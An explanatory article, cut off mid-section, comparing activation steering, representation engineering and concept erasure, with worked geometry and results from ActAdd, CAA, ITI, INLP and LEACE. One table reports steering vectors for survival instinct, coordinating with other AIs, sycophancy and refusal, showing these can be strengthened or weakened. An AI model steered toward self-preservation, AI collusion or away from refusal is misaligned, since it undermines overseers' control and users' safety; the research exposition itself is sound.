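# Activation steering, representation engineering and concept erasure: do they make the same linear edit?

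## What are these methods, and why might they be the same thing?

Activation steering, representation engineering and concept erasure are methods that change what a trained neural network does by editing its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Each method uses example texts to find a direction that represents a concept, such as truthfulness, toxicity or the gender of the person a text describes, and then edits the activations along that direction. Steering methods mostly add or subtract the direction to push the output towards or away from the concept. Erasure methods project the direction out so that a simple classifier can no longer detect the concept in the activations.

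The two families developed in largely separate literatures, but their formulas look alike, and several start from the same quantity, the difference between two averages. Deciding whether they make the same edit requires a few definitions.

### Activations and where they sit

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector is the starting value of the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe the stream as a running total, with each layer computing something from the current value and adding the result back. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens using several attention heads that work in parallel, each adding its own vector to the stream. The other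 part, a multilayer perceptron, does the layer's remaining nonlinear computation. After the last layer, the model uses the stream's value at the final token to predict the next token.

An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token position. The main experiments in *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model. In that model, h has 1,600 numbers and can be edited at any of 48 layers. An edit can change the residual stream itself or the output of a single attention head before that output is added to the stream. Because the stream is a running total, a vector added at layer 6 becomes part of the input to every later layer.

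### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept might be a direction comes from word vectors. Researchers found in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", suggesting that the same direction separates male words from female ones. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularising the term, and counts 16 papers that had used it by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the hypothesis by describing an activation as a point with a position along each of thousands of directions, many of which correspond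 to something useful for prediction.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims that "linear" can cover: a simple classifier can read the concept off the activation, moving the activation along a direction changes the output, and the activation as a whole is a sum of such directions. A direction that is good for reading a concept need not be good for changing it. Lee and colleagues report that Park and colleagues unified the first two claims mathematically by choosing a suitable way to measure lengths and angles. However, that theory applies only to a model's last layer, and Turner and colleagues found steering most effective in the middle layers.

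The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. Some language models, for instance, place the days of the week on a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions is well supported, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Whether a concept appears as a direction can also depend on how it is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" discs from "yours".

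A linear concept can also span several directions, so a method that edits only one may leave part of the concept unchanged. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones, then trained a second, constrained to be orthogonal to the first, and the second still beat chance. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) found gender spread over dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions in word embeddings.

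### The vocabulary in one small picture

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂), so that every text is a dot on a sheet of graph paper. The concept label Z is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it does not, and half the texts have it. Let the dots without the concept average (1, 1) and those with it average (3, 1). The mean difference δ is the second average minus the first:

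δ = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).

It is an arrow two units long, pointing right.

The dots in each group scatter around their average, and the covariance matrix describes the scatter. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and its off-diagonal entries record how far the two numbers rise and fall together. Σ stands for the covariance of all the dots, and Σ_W for the covariance within each group. Let h₁ have variance 2 and h₂ variance 1 within each group, with a covariance of 1 between them:

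Σ_W = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

On the paper this makes two identical ellipses side by side, both leaning to the right.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict Z from h. It computes a weighted sum wᵀh and compares it with a threshold, so its weights w are a direction. Li and colleagues trained one probe for each attention head of LLaMA-7B, on true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Many of the probes were no more accurate than random guessing (50%), but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

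Which weights separate the two ellipses best? The obvious guess is δ, which means looking at h₁ alone. The averages are then 2 apart and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so if the scatter is Gaussian (bell-shaped), a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies 24% of the dots. The second number helps, even though its average is the same in both groups. Since it rises and falls with h₁, it shows how much of a high h₁ is mere scatter. The difference h₁ − h₂ still puts the averages 2 apart, but its variance is only 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and the error falls to 16%. Those weights, (1, −1), come from correcting the mean difference for the scatter:

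Σ_W⁻¹δ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] (2, 0) = (2, −2).

This is the Fisher direction. For two Gaussian groups with the same covariance, no linear classifier does better than one that uses it. Here it lies 45 degrees away from δ. If the ellipses were circles, the two directions would be the same.

Now for the edits. An additive edit moves every dot by the same arrow, h' = h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. A projective edit first measures how much of a direction each dot contains and then subtracts that amount. The plainest kind is the orthogonal projection, which for a direction u of length 1 is

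h' = h − (uᵀh)u.

When u points along δ, this sets h₁ to zero, so both ellipses collapse onto the vertical axis and both averages move to (0, 1). The result is linearly guarded, meaning no linear classifier can predict Z from it better than a constant guess. Linear guardedness holds exactly when the two groups have the same average, a theorem that *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) restates from the erasure literature.

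In that formula, the vector u is both the measuring direction, which determines how much to remove, and the edit direction, along which the dot moves. A projection that uses different vectors for the two is oblique. For example, we could measure with the Fisher weights, h₁ − h₂, and still move the dot horizontally. The average (3, 1) then moves left by 2, to (1, 1), while the average (1, 1) stays where it is. This edit also guards the concept, but it puts the dots in different places.

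The last distinction is between linear and affine maps. A linear map, h' = Wh, multiplies by a matrix and leaves the origin in place. An affine map, h' = Wh + b, can also add a fixed vector b. The orthogonal projection above is linear. Its reference point, the activation at which the amount of the concept counts as zero, is the origin, so it sends every dot to h₁ = 0, below the average of either group. An affine projection can instead use the overall average, (2, 1), as its reference point and send every dot to h₁ = 2. Adding a vector is also affine, with W the identity matrix and b = αv.

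### Two lines of work

Concept erasure began as work on fairness. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences between gendered word pairs such as "he" and "she", extracted the main directions among them, and zeroed the components along those directions in the vectors of words that ought to be neutral. Ravfogel and colleagues objected that a few hand-picked directions miss most of the gender information. In April 2020 they introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction it used, and repeats. They wanted decisions on hiring or loans that do not depend on race, gender or age. Others used the same method to test whether a model relies on a concept, by projecting the concept out and checking whether performance on some task drops. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from June 2023, replaced the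 repeated training with a formula for the affine edit that prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept while changing the activations as little as possible.

Steering methods were developed to change a model's outputs, and four of them appeared within about six months. Li and colleagues released inference-time intervention in June 2023. They had noticed that probes inside LLaMA-7B were about 40 percentage points more accurate about truth than the model's generated answers, and they tried to close the gap by shifting selected attention heads in a truthful direction. In August, Turner and colleagues released activation addition to control sentiment, topic and style without labelled data or optimisation. They subtracted the activations of one prompt ("Hate") from those of another ("Love") to get their vector.

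In October 2023, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al.) presented a broader programme for reading and controlling concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. In December, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al.) described averaging the difference in activations over hundreds of prompt pairs to get less noisy vectors for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

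The steering papers cite one another. Li and colleagues cite the 2023 post by Turner and others that first described activation addition, and Turner and colleagues write that inference-time intervention "independently developed a similar method". Panickssery and colleagues cite all three predecessors and note that inference-time intervention also extracts its vector from a difference of means. Neither they nor Li and colleagues cite work on erasure.

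Zou and colleagues are the exception. They list several erasure papers, which they connect with machine unlearning (making a model forget), and their operations include both projection and addition. "Representation engineering" has therefore covered both kinds of edit from the start. No paper made the connection between erasure and steering its main point until Singh and colleagues' in 2024.

### Same direction, same edit?

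We have good reason to suspect that steering and concept erasure are a single method. Both descend from arithmetic on word vectors. Zou and colleagues find their direction by taking the main component of differences between paired activations, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with word pairs to remove gender. Both methods also involve the mean difference: contrastive activation addition uses it as the steering vector, and linear guardedness amounts to making it zero.

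Singh and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that erasure and steering are the same. Erasing toxicity from a model may leave it unable to tell toxic text from harmless text, and it could then produce more toxic text than before. Steering is meant to make the model produce only harmless text.

Whether the methods find the same direction is a separate question from whether they do the same thing with it. In the small picture, subtracting δ from every dot moves the averages from (3, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 1) and (−1, 1). They are as far apart as before, and a linear probe separates the groups just as well. Projecting out the same δ brings the averages together, so two methods can share a direction and still make different edits. The result of a projection also depends on the direction used, since an orthogonal projection along the Fisher direction sends the averages to (2, 2) and (1, 1),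 which still differ. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, likewise treat identifying a concept and controlling it as separate steps. They wrote their survey after a year in which more than 100 papers had appeared, and complained of "conceptual confusions" in the field.

Zou and colleagues distinguish experiments that stimulate or suppress an activity, which show that it can cause a behaviour, from experiments that remove it, which show whether the behaviour depends on it. If steering away from a concept and erasing it were the same operation, researchers could pool results from both literatures, and a vector's success in one kind of test would be some evidence that it would pass the other. Otherwise, researchers could infer little about one operation from success with the other.

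Failures would carry over in the same way. Singh and colleagues note that linear guardedness does not protect against nonlinear classifiers, so subtracting a steering vector to remove a concept would have at least the same limitation. Panickssery and colleagues found that large steering strengths degrade the quality of the text. An orthogonal projection has no adjustable strength. It removes the activation's whole component along the chosen direction, which may be far larger in one text than in another.

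## How do activation addition, inference-time intervention and representation engineering work?

The steering methods differ in which texts they need, how they compute the direction, where they apply the edit and how far it moves the activation.

### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the revised version of the paper that introduced activation addition, start from two prompts. One has the property they want in the output, and the other has its opposite or simply lacks it. "Love" and "Hate" make one such pair; "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" make another. The procedure is short:

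1. Pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer l.
3. Subtract one recording from the other, position by position: h_A = h₊ − h₋.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add c·h_A to the stream at layer l, starting at the first token, and let the model continue.

The injection coefficient c sets the strength of the edit. Turner and colleagues usually searched coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24, and found that good settings for one vector also worked for others. The steering vector is a short sequence of vectors, one for each token position in the contrasting prompts, so the edit directly changes only the first few positions of the user's text and affects later tokens through the attention heads.

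Their running example is a wedding vector in GPT-2-XL. Adding it at layer 6, the best layer for this vector, raised the share of completions containing a wedding-related word from about 2% to more than 90%. Layer 6 of 48 is early for a method that generally works best in the middle layers. They also sampled 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The vector lowered perplexity on wedding sentences and left it about the same on others. It made a negligible difference on nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences testing general knowledge. Steering had less effect for other topics. At c = 2, steered completions were on topic 5–20% more often, as judged by GPT-3.5, except for "art", which fell below that range.

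The tests on newer models gave smaller effects. On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, steering cut the average toxicity score of OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, from 0.134 to 0.112, and that of LLaMA-3-8B from 0.114 to 0.108. In a sentiment test, the model had to continue a negative film review in a positive tone. Steering raised LLaMA-3's success rate from 42% to 67% and OPT's from 45% to 56%. Turner and colleagues call the LLaMA-3 result the state of the art. On OPT, however, PREADD, which changes the next-token probabilities rather than the activations, reached 62%, though its text was far less fluent. Steering also made OPT's text less fluent, roughly doubling its disfluency score from 9.4 to 21.

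The method's main weakness is that it relies on a single pair of prompts. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, frequency and the phrases they tend to appear in, and the subtraction keeps all these differences. The result is δ + ε, where δ is the average difference over many such pairs and ε is whatever is specific to this pair, and the procedure doesn't separate the two. Turner and colleagues tried various pairs until they found ones that worked, and list some that failed.

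### Contrastive activation addition

Averaging over many pairs can reduce this error. If the ε of each pair is independent, the typical error is divided by the square root of the number of pairs, so an average over 400 pairs has a twentieth of the error of a single pair.

Panickssery and colleagues built their pairs from multiple-choice questions with two answers. Both members of a pair contain the same question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the answer that does not, so the two texts differ in a single token. The activation a comes from the position of that letter, and the steering vector at a given layer is

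v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, positive letter) − a(question, negative letter)].

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is exactly the mean difference δ for this set of texts. Pairing improves the choice of texts but doesn't change the formula. The letters "A" and "B" still produce different activations whatever the question, and this difference cancels out of the average only if "A" is the positive answer about as often as "B".

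While the model generates its answer, the method adds αv to the residual stream of one layer at every position after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to a common length, so a multiplier of 1 changes the activations by the same amount for each behaviour. They did not rescale across layers, although activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer. They acknowledge that using a constant multiplier may therefore have skewed their search for the best layer.

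They tested seven behaviours on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, with 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Layer 13 worked best in the smaller model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the larger. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, with the vector subtracted, absent or added at layer 13.

| Behaviour | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
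|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

For six behaviours, adding the vector increased the behaviour and subtracting it reduced it. Sycophancy fell whether the researchers added the vector or subtracted it. Steering also had an effect beyond that of instructions. A system prompt asking for corrigible answers raised the corrigibility figure from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93.

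Free-form answers are a harder test, because the vector comes from single letters. GPT-4 rated how much the smaller model's answers showed each behaviour. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the average rating for corrigibility from 2.8 to 4.7, and adding the immediate-reward vector raised the average for that behaviour from 1.7 to 4.4. The refusal vector made no difference at this strength. The sycophancy vector, which had failed on multiple-choice questions, raised the rating from 0.6 to 1.3. The effect of finetuning the model on the same sycophancy questions did not carry over to free-form answers.

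Panickssery and colleagues conclude that steering does not significantly affect general ability. They tested this on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, reduced to two options each. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The lowest score came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which removed almost half of the model's margin over the 0.50 expected from guessing.

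The same vectors could also measure behaviour. When the model declined to help with hacking an account, its activations had a positive component along the refusal vector on the tokens of "I cannot help" and a negative one on the tokens describing the hack. The size of an edit could depend on this component, but contrastive activation addition adds the same αv to every activation.

### Inference-time intervention

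Li and colleagues edit the outputs of individual attention heads. The misconception questions they used to train their probes come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 such questions. Joining each question to its true and false answers gave 5,918 labelled examples. They then proceeded as follows:

1. For every head, record its output at the last token of each example.
2. Train a linear probe on four fifths of the examples to predict whether the answer is true, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
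3. Keep the K heads whose probes were most accurate.
4. For each of these heads, choose a truthful direction θ and compute σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
5. While the model generates its answer, shift the output of each chosen head: h' = h + ασθ.

A search over settings led to K = 48, out of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B, and α = 15. On TruthfulQA, editing only the selected heads scored 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for editing all of them, each at its own best strength.

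The shift does not depend on the text. Li and colleagues point out that the shifts to all the edited heads in a layer combine into one constant vector, which can be stored in the model's weights as a bias term. Inference-time intervention is therefore strictly an additive edit.

The edit is also very large. When two groups are about equal in size, the overall variance along a direction equals the variance within the groups plus the square of half the distance between their averages. That distance therefore can't exceed about 2σ, and a shift of 15σ is more than seven times as long. In the small picture of the previous section, the averages are 2 apart and σ along δ is √3 ≈ 1.7, so the edit would move a dot from the group without the concept about 26 units to the right, far past the group that has it. Inference-time intervention pushes the head's output well outside its usual range, rather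 than turning the activation of a false answer into that of a typical true one. The text may stay readable because each head supplies only a small part of the stream.

Two natural candidates for θ were the vector of probe weights and the mean difference, which Li and colleagues call the mass mean shift. With the probe weights as θ, the probe's estimate that an answer is true is p = sigmoid(θᵀh), where the sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of log p with respect to h is then (1 − p)θ, so moving h along the weights raises the probe's estimate fastest, but the rest of the model may not respond to the same direction. Li and colleagues compared both candidates with a random direction and with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels, using the best α for each direction. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied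 by the share of informative ones, as judged by two finetuned versions of GPT-3. The last column shows how far the edit moved the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text, measured as a KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions don't change.

| Direction | α | True × informative | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
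| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Steering along the mean difference gained almost 12 points, compared with about 4 for the probe weights. The mean difference also disturbed the model's ordinary predictions more than four times as much, so part of its lead may come from a stronger effective intervention. Li and colleagues report that it held up better at greater strengths, and they used it in all their other experiments. The final method therefore uses probes to choose the heads and the mean difference to shift their activations.

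The intervention raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B finetuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. With only 5% of the questions available for finding directions, the original LLaMA-7B's score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt did better, at 49.5%, and combining the two methods gave 51.4%. Directions found on TruthfulQA also slightly improved scores on other datasets, such as from 46.6% to 51.3% on real questions from Google users. When the intervention was too strong, the model increasingly answered "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative.

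### Reading vectors in representation engineering

Zou and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, whereas the other methods subtract averages or train a classifier. They call the whole procedure linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans, and call its output a reading vector.

Zou and colleagues first put each text into a template that focuses the model on the concept. For truthfulness, the template presents a question and an answer and breaks off at "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". They use the activation at the last token as the data point for that text. They then group the texts into pairs, typically between 5 and 128 of them, subtract the two activations in each pair, scale every difference to a standard size and take the first principal component of the differences.

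For concepts such as truthfulness or utility, the pairs are random by default, so building them doesn't require knowing which member has more of the concept. Labels are used afterwards to decide which end of the axis means "more" and, in some experiments, to choose the layer. Power is one exception, because Zou and colleagues found that its directions generalised better when the pairs came from labelled rankings and the two scenarios differed widely in power.

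Random pairing makes the two activations in each pair independent, so their difference has covariance 2Σ, twice that of the activations themselves. Apart from the rescaling, the first principal component of the differences is therefore the direction in which the activations vary most. It represents the concept only if the concept is the main thing that varies. This helps to explain why accuracy on utility dropped sharply when Zou and colleagues fed in the scenarios without the template.

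Representation engineering uses a different method for "functions", its term for things a model does, such as being honest or seeking power. It runs the same text under two opposed instructions, for example to act as an honest person and as a dishonest one. The instructions identify the two sides of each pair, even though no one has labelled the texts. The method then takes the difference between the activations in each pair and multiplies every other difference by −1 before applying PCA.

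The method depends on that change of sign because PCA conventionally starts by centring its inputs, or subtracting their mean. If every difference were honest minus dishonest, each would have the form δ + ε, their mean would be δ, and centring would remove the δ that the researchers wanted to find. PCA would then find only the main direction of variation in ε. In the small picture, that would be the long axis of the ellipses, roughly (1, 0.6), regardless of where the two averages lay. With alternating signs, the mean is close to zero, so centring preserves the contrast between +δ and −δ. Random pairs don't need their signs alternated, because either member is equally likely to come first.

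The centring also appears in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024), which adapts the representation engineering code for another software package. It subtracts the mean of the differences before running PCA, and uses labels only to set the sign. It also offers the difference between the averages of two labelled groups as an alternative. A companion file, *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_reading_pipeline* (Floyed, 2024), subtracts each second text's activation from the one before it. It does not scale the differences to a standard size, although the paper prescribes it, and it does not alternate their signs. Users have to alternate the signs themselves by varying which member of a pair comes first. An adaptation is only indirect evidence about the original code, but it shows that someone could easily lose the concept while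 following the method.

The blogger bamdad ran into this problem in *Two bugs in repeng*, when testing a library for making steering vectors on data in which every pair had the same positive text. Centring then leaves only the variation among the negative texts. The direction the library returned matched the first principal component of the negatives alone, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer. The library's directions from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, while the mean differences from the same halves had a similarity of 0.98. The blogger makes no claim about pairs whose positive texts vary.

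Reading vectors can detect a concept well when the pairs and template suit it. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat ranked the true answer first 29.9% of the time. When Zou and colleagues instead chose the answer with the highest reading along the truthfulness vector, they were right 65.9% to 69.8% of the time, depending on which texts they used to find the vector.

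### Control operators, including a projection

Having found a vector v, Zou and colleagues list three operations that can apply it to an activation. In the notation used so far, and leaving out the strength coefficient, they are:

- **Linear combination:** h' = h ± v.
- **Piecewise operation:** h' = h + sign(hᵀv) v.
- **Projection:** h' = h − (hᵀv / ‖v‖²) v.

Linear combination is the same additive edit that the other steering methods use. The piecewise operation measures the activation along the direction but uses only the sign of the result, pushing the activation further to whichever side of the origin it is already on. In the small picture, where both averages have a positive h₁, most dots in both groups would move right.

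The projection is the orthogonal projection from the previous section, with u = v/‖v‖ and the origin as the reference point. Doubling the length of v doubles the effect of a linear combination but doesn't change the projection, because the length cancels. The same vector can therefore be used for both steering and erasure.

Zou and colleagues used projection mainly as a diagnostic. They compared several ways of finding a utility direction in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, using pairs of everyday scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. They measured how well each direction classified new scenarios, whether adding or subtracting it changed the sentiment of the model's continuations, and how much accuracy fell after they projected it out. The mean difference performed best across the three tests, and PCA was also strong. The weights of a logistic regression, a common kind of linear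 probe, classified best but hardly changed the continuations. The direction they call the prompt difference shows that adding a direction and projecting it out can differ in effect. It classified and steered well, but projecting it out caused no noticeable drop in accuracy.

For control itself, they relied on addition. The adapted code in Floyed (2024), *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_control_reading_vec*, likewise supports linear combination and the piecewise operation, but projection produces a "not implemented" error. The file also has an optional setting that rescales each edited activation to its length before the edit. With that setting on, even linear combination is no longer strictly an additive edit, because the net change depends on h.

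Zou and colleagues saw a drawback in the fixed reading vector, which shifts every activation the same way, and proposed two alternatives. The first, a contrast vector, is calculated from the input itself. The model processes the user's text under two opposed instructions, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference between the resulting activations is added to those of the normal run. The added vector v therefore varies with the text. When several layers are to change, the vectors are calculated from the earliest layer upwards, so that each one takes account of the edits below it. The extra runs more than triple the computation. The second alternative, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), trains a small set of additional weights to reproduce the shifted activations, after which generation takes no more computation than usual.

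On the same TruthfulQA questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 35.9% without intervention. A variant of activation addition raised this to 38.8%, the reading vector to 42.4%, LoRRA to 47.5% and the contrast vector to 54.0%. The order was the same for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 31.0% to 34.1% with the reading vector and to 47.9% with the contrast vector. Fixed vectors therefore raised scores by about 3 to 7 points, and methods that let the change depend on the input produced the large improvements. Li and colleagues' scores are not comparable with these because they come from different models and mostly from generated answers.

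### Reliability in later work

Contrastive activation addition adds the same vector however much of the behaviour is already present, so the chosen strength does not fully determine the result and can be right for one prompt but excessive for another. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of the method. In the small picture, adding δ moves a dot at (1, 1) to (3, 1), the average of the group with the concept. A dot that starts at (3, 1) moves to (5, 1), further out than most texts that have the concept.

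Reliability was still an open problem in 2025. Results remained sensitive to settings such as the layer and strength, which researchers have to find by trial and error, and steering could lower a model's general performance. The original experiments had already shown signs of these problems. Scores fell again at high strength, and a sycophancy vector worked in one format but not another.

Researchers also change these methods when they reuse them, which makes results harder to compare. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied contrastive activation addition to refusal in Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trying every layer. It followed Panickssery and colleagues in taking the difference between paired activations at the last token, but added the resulting vector at every token position, whereas the original method leaves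 the activations of the user's prompt unchanged.

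## How do INLP and LEACE erase a concept?

INLP and LEACE both aim for linear guardedness. INLP works iteratively, training one classifier after another, while LEACE takes a single step, using a formula that follows from a theorem about what an edit has to delete.

### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear classifier with weights w depends on an activation only through wᵀh. If an edit makes wᵀh zero for every text, that classifier has nothing left to go on. The vectors with wᵀh = 0 form the nullspace of w, and the orthogonal projection moves each activation to the nearest point in it. Ravfogel and colleagues built INLP from this step:

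1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept label Z from the activations.
2. Project the classifier's weight vector out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

Every new weight vector is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so the projections combine into a single orthogonal projection. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

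One round is rarely enough, because the classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from the mean difference. After w has been projected out, the gap between the two group averages is

δ' = δ − (wᵀδ / ‖w‖²) w.

The remaining difference between the averages is the part of δ at right angles to w, with length ‖δ‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between δ and w. It is zero only if w is parallel to δ. Otherwise the averages still differ, and the next classifier can use the difference.

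In the small picture, the best classifier has the Fisher weights (1, −1), and projecting them out leaves a gap of (1, 1) between the averages. A second classifier then misclassifies 33% of the dots, compared with 16% for the first and 50% for guessing. Its weights point along (1, 1), and projecting those out as well sends every dot to the origin, so INLP erases the concept along with everything else.

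Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so the loss is more gradual. In their first experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues took word vectors for the most male-biased and most female-biased words in a large vocabulary. A linear classifier told the two groups apart perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions such as "he" minus "she" reduced it only to 80.7%.

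They then applied INLP to a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography, using representations from BERT, an early transformer. After 300 rounds, the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession had fallen from 0.184 to 0.095, and overall accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### R-LACE and mean projection

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats erasure as a game between two players. One chooses an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions, aiming to maximize the loss of the best linear classifier the other can train on what remains. For linear regression the game has an exact solution, which is to remove the covariance between the activations and the label. With a two-valued label, that covariance is parallel to δ. INLP would instead start by removing the direction of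 the regression weights, which is generally different. For classification there was no such formula, so the paper's method, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), also allows weighted averages of projections. This makes the set of options convex, and alternating gradient steps for the two players then find a good solution.

On BERT's representations of the biographies, without finetuning, the difference was large:

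| Edit | Dimensions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Guessing the most common label | – | 53.5% | 30.0% |

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used a much simpler method that also needs only one dimension. They projected out δ itself and called this mean projection. They note that the usual INLP classifier, a support vector machine, chooses its weights mainly from the examples nearest the boundary. Examples deep inside each group hardly affect the weights, although they largely determine the averages. On the word vectors, one mean projection reduced accuracy on gender to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to match it. Mean projection also disturbed the vectors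 less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, whereas the full run of INLP changed 43.

After 35 rounds of INLP, the word vectors agreed better with human judgements of similarity, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got an average of 0.478 with one mean projection followed by 34 random projections, so the improvement came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender.

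The number of rounds INLP takes depends on how far each classifier's weights lie from δ, and a single well-chosen projection can be enough however many rounds INLP takes. This casts doubt on the conclusion Ravfogel and colleagues drew from INLP that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. The same reasoning applies to Li and colleagues' second truthfulness probe, which beat chance although its weights were orthogonal to the first probe's. Such a probe can succeed whenever δ is not exactly parallel to the first probe's weights.

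### What an edit has to delete

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved why removing the mean difference works. Its definition of linear guardedness makes "better than a constant guess" precise. A linear classifier gives each text a score b + wᵀh, and a loss function penalises scores that fit the label badly. The loss must be convex in the score, as the logistic and squared losses are. The activations linearly guard Z if, for every such loss, no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant score.

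The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

- the activations linearly guard Z;
- the two groups have the same average activation, so δ = 0;
- Cov(h, Z), the covariance between the activations and the label, is zero.

The last two are the same condition in different notation. If a share p of the texts has the concept, then the average of the texts with it differs from the overall average μ by (1 − p)δ, and

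Cov(h, Z) = p(1 − p)δ.

Equal group averages imply guardedness. If we replace each text's activation with the average of its group, the average loss of a linear classifier can't increase, because the loss is convex (Jensen's inequality). When the groups have the same average, every text now has the same activation and gets the same score. So a constant score does at least as well as any linear classifier.

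For the converse, start from the best constant guess under the logistic loss, which has w = 0 and gives every text the probability p. The gradient of the average loss with respect to w at that point is

E[(p − Z)h] = −Cov(h, Z).

If the covariance isn't zero, moving w a small step along it gives a classifier with a lower loss than the constant guess. Guardedness therefore requires Cov(h, Z) = 0.

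The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose that nine texts in one group have the value −1 and the tenth has +9, and that the other group has the same values with the signs reversed. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression can do no better than a constant prediction, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the texts correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in mean projection, where a few outliers can pull an average far from most of its group. He, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still rank texts by concept better than chance when the averages are equal.

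The theorem leads directly to a test for any affine edit h' = Ph + b. Adding a constant doesn't affect a covariance, so

Cov(h', Z) = P Cov(h, Z).

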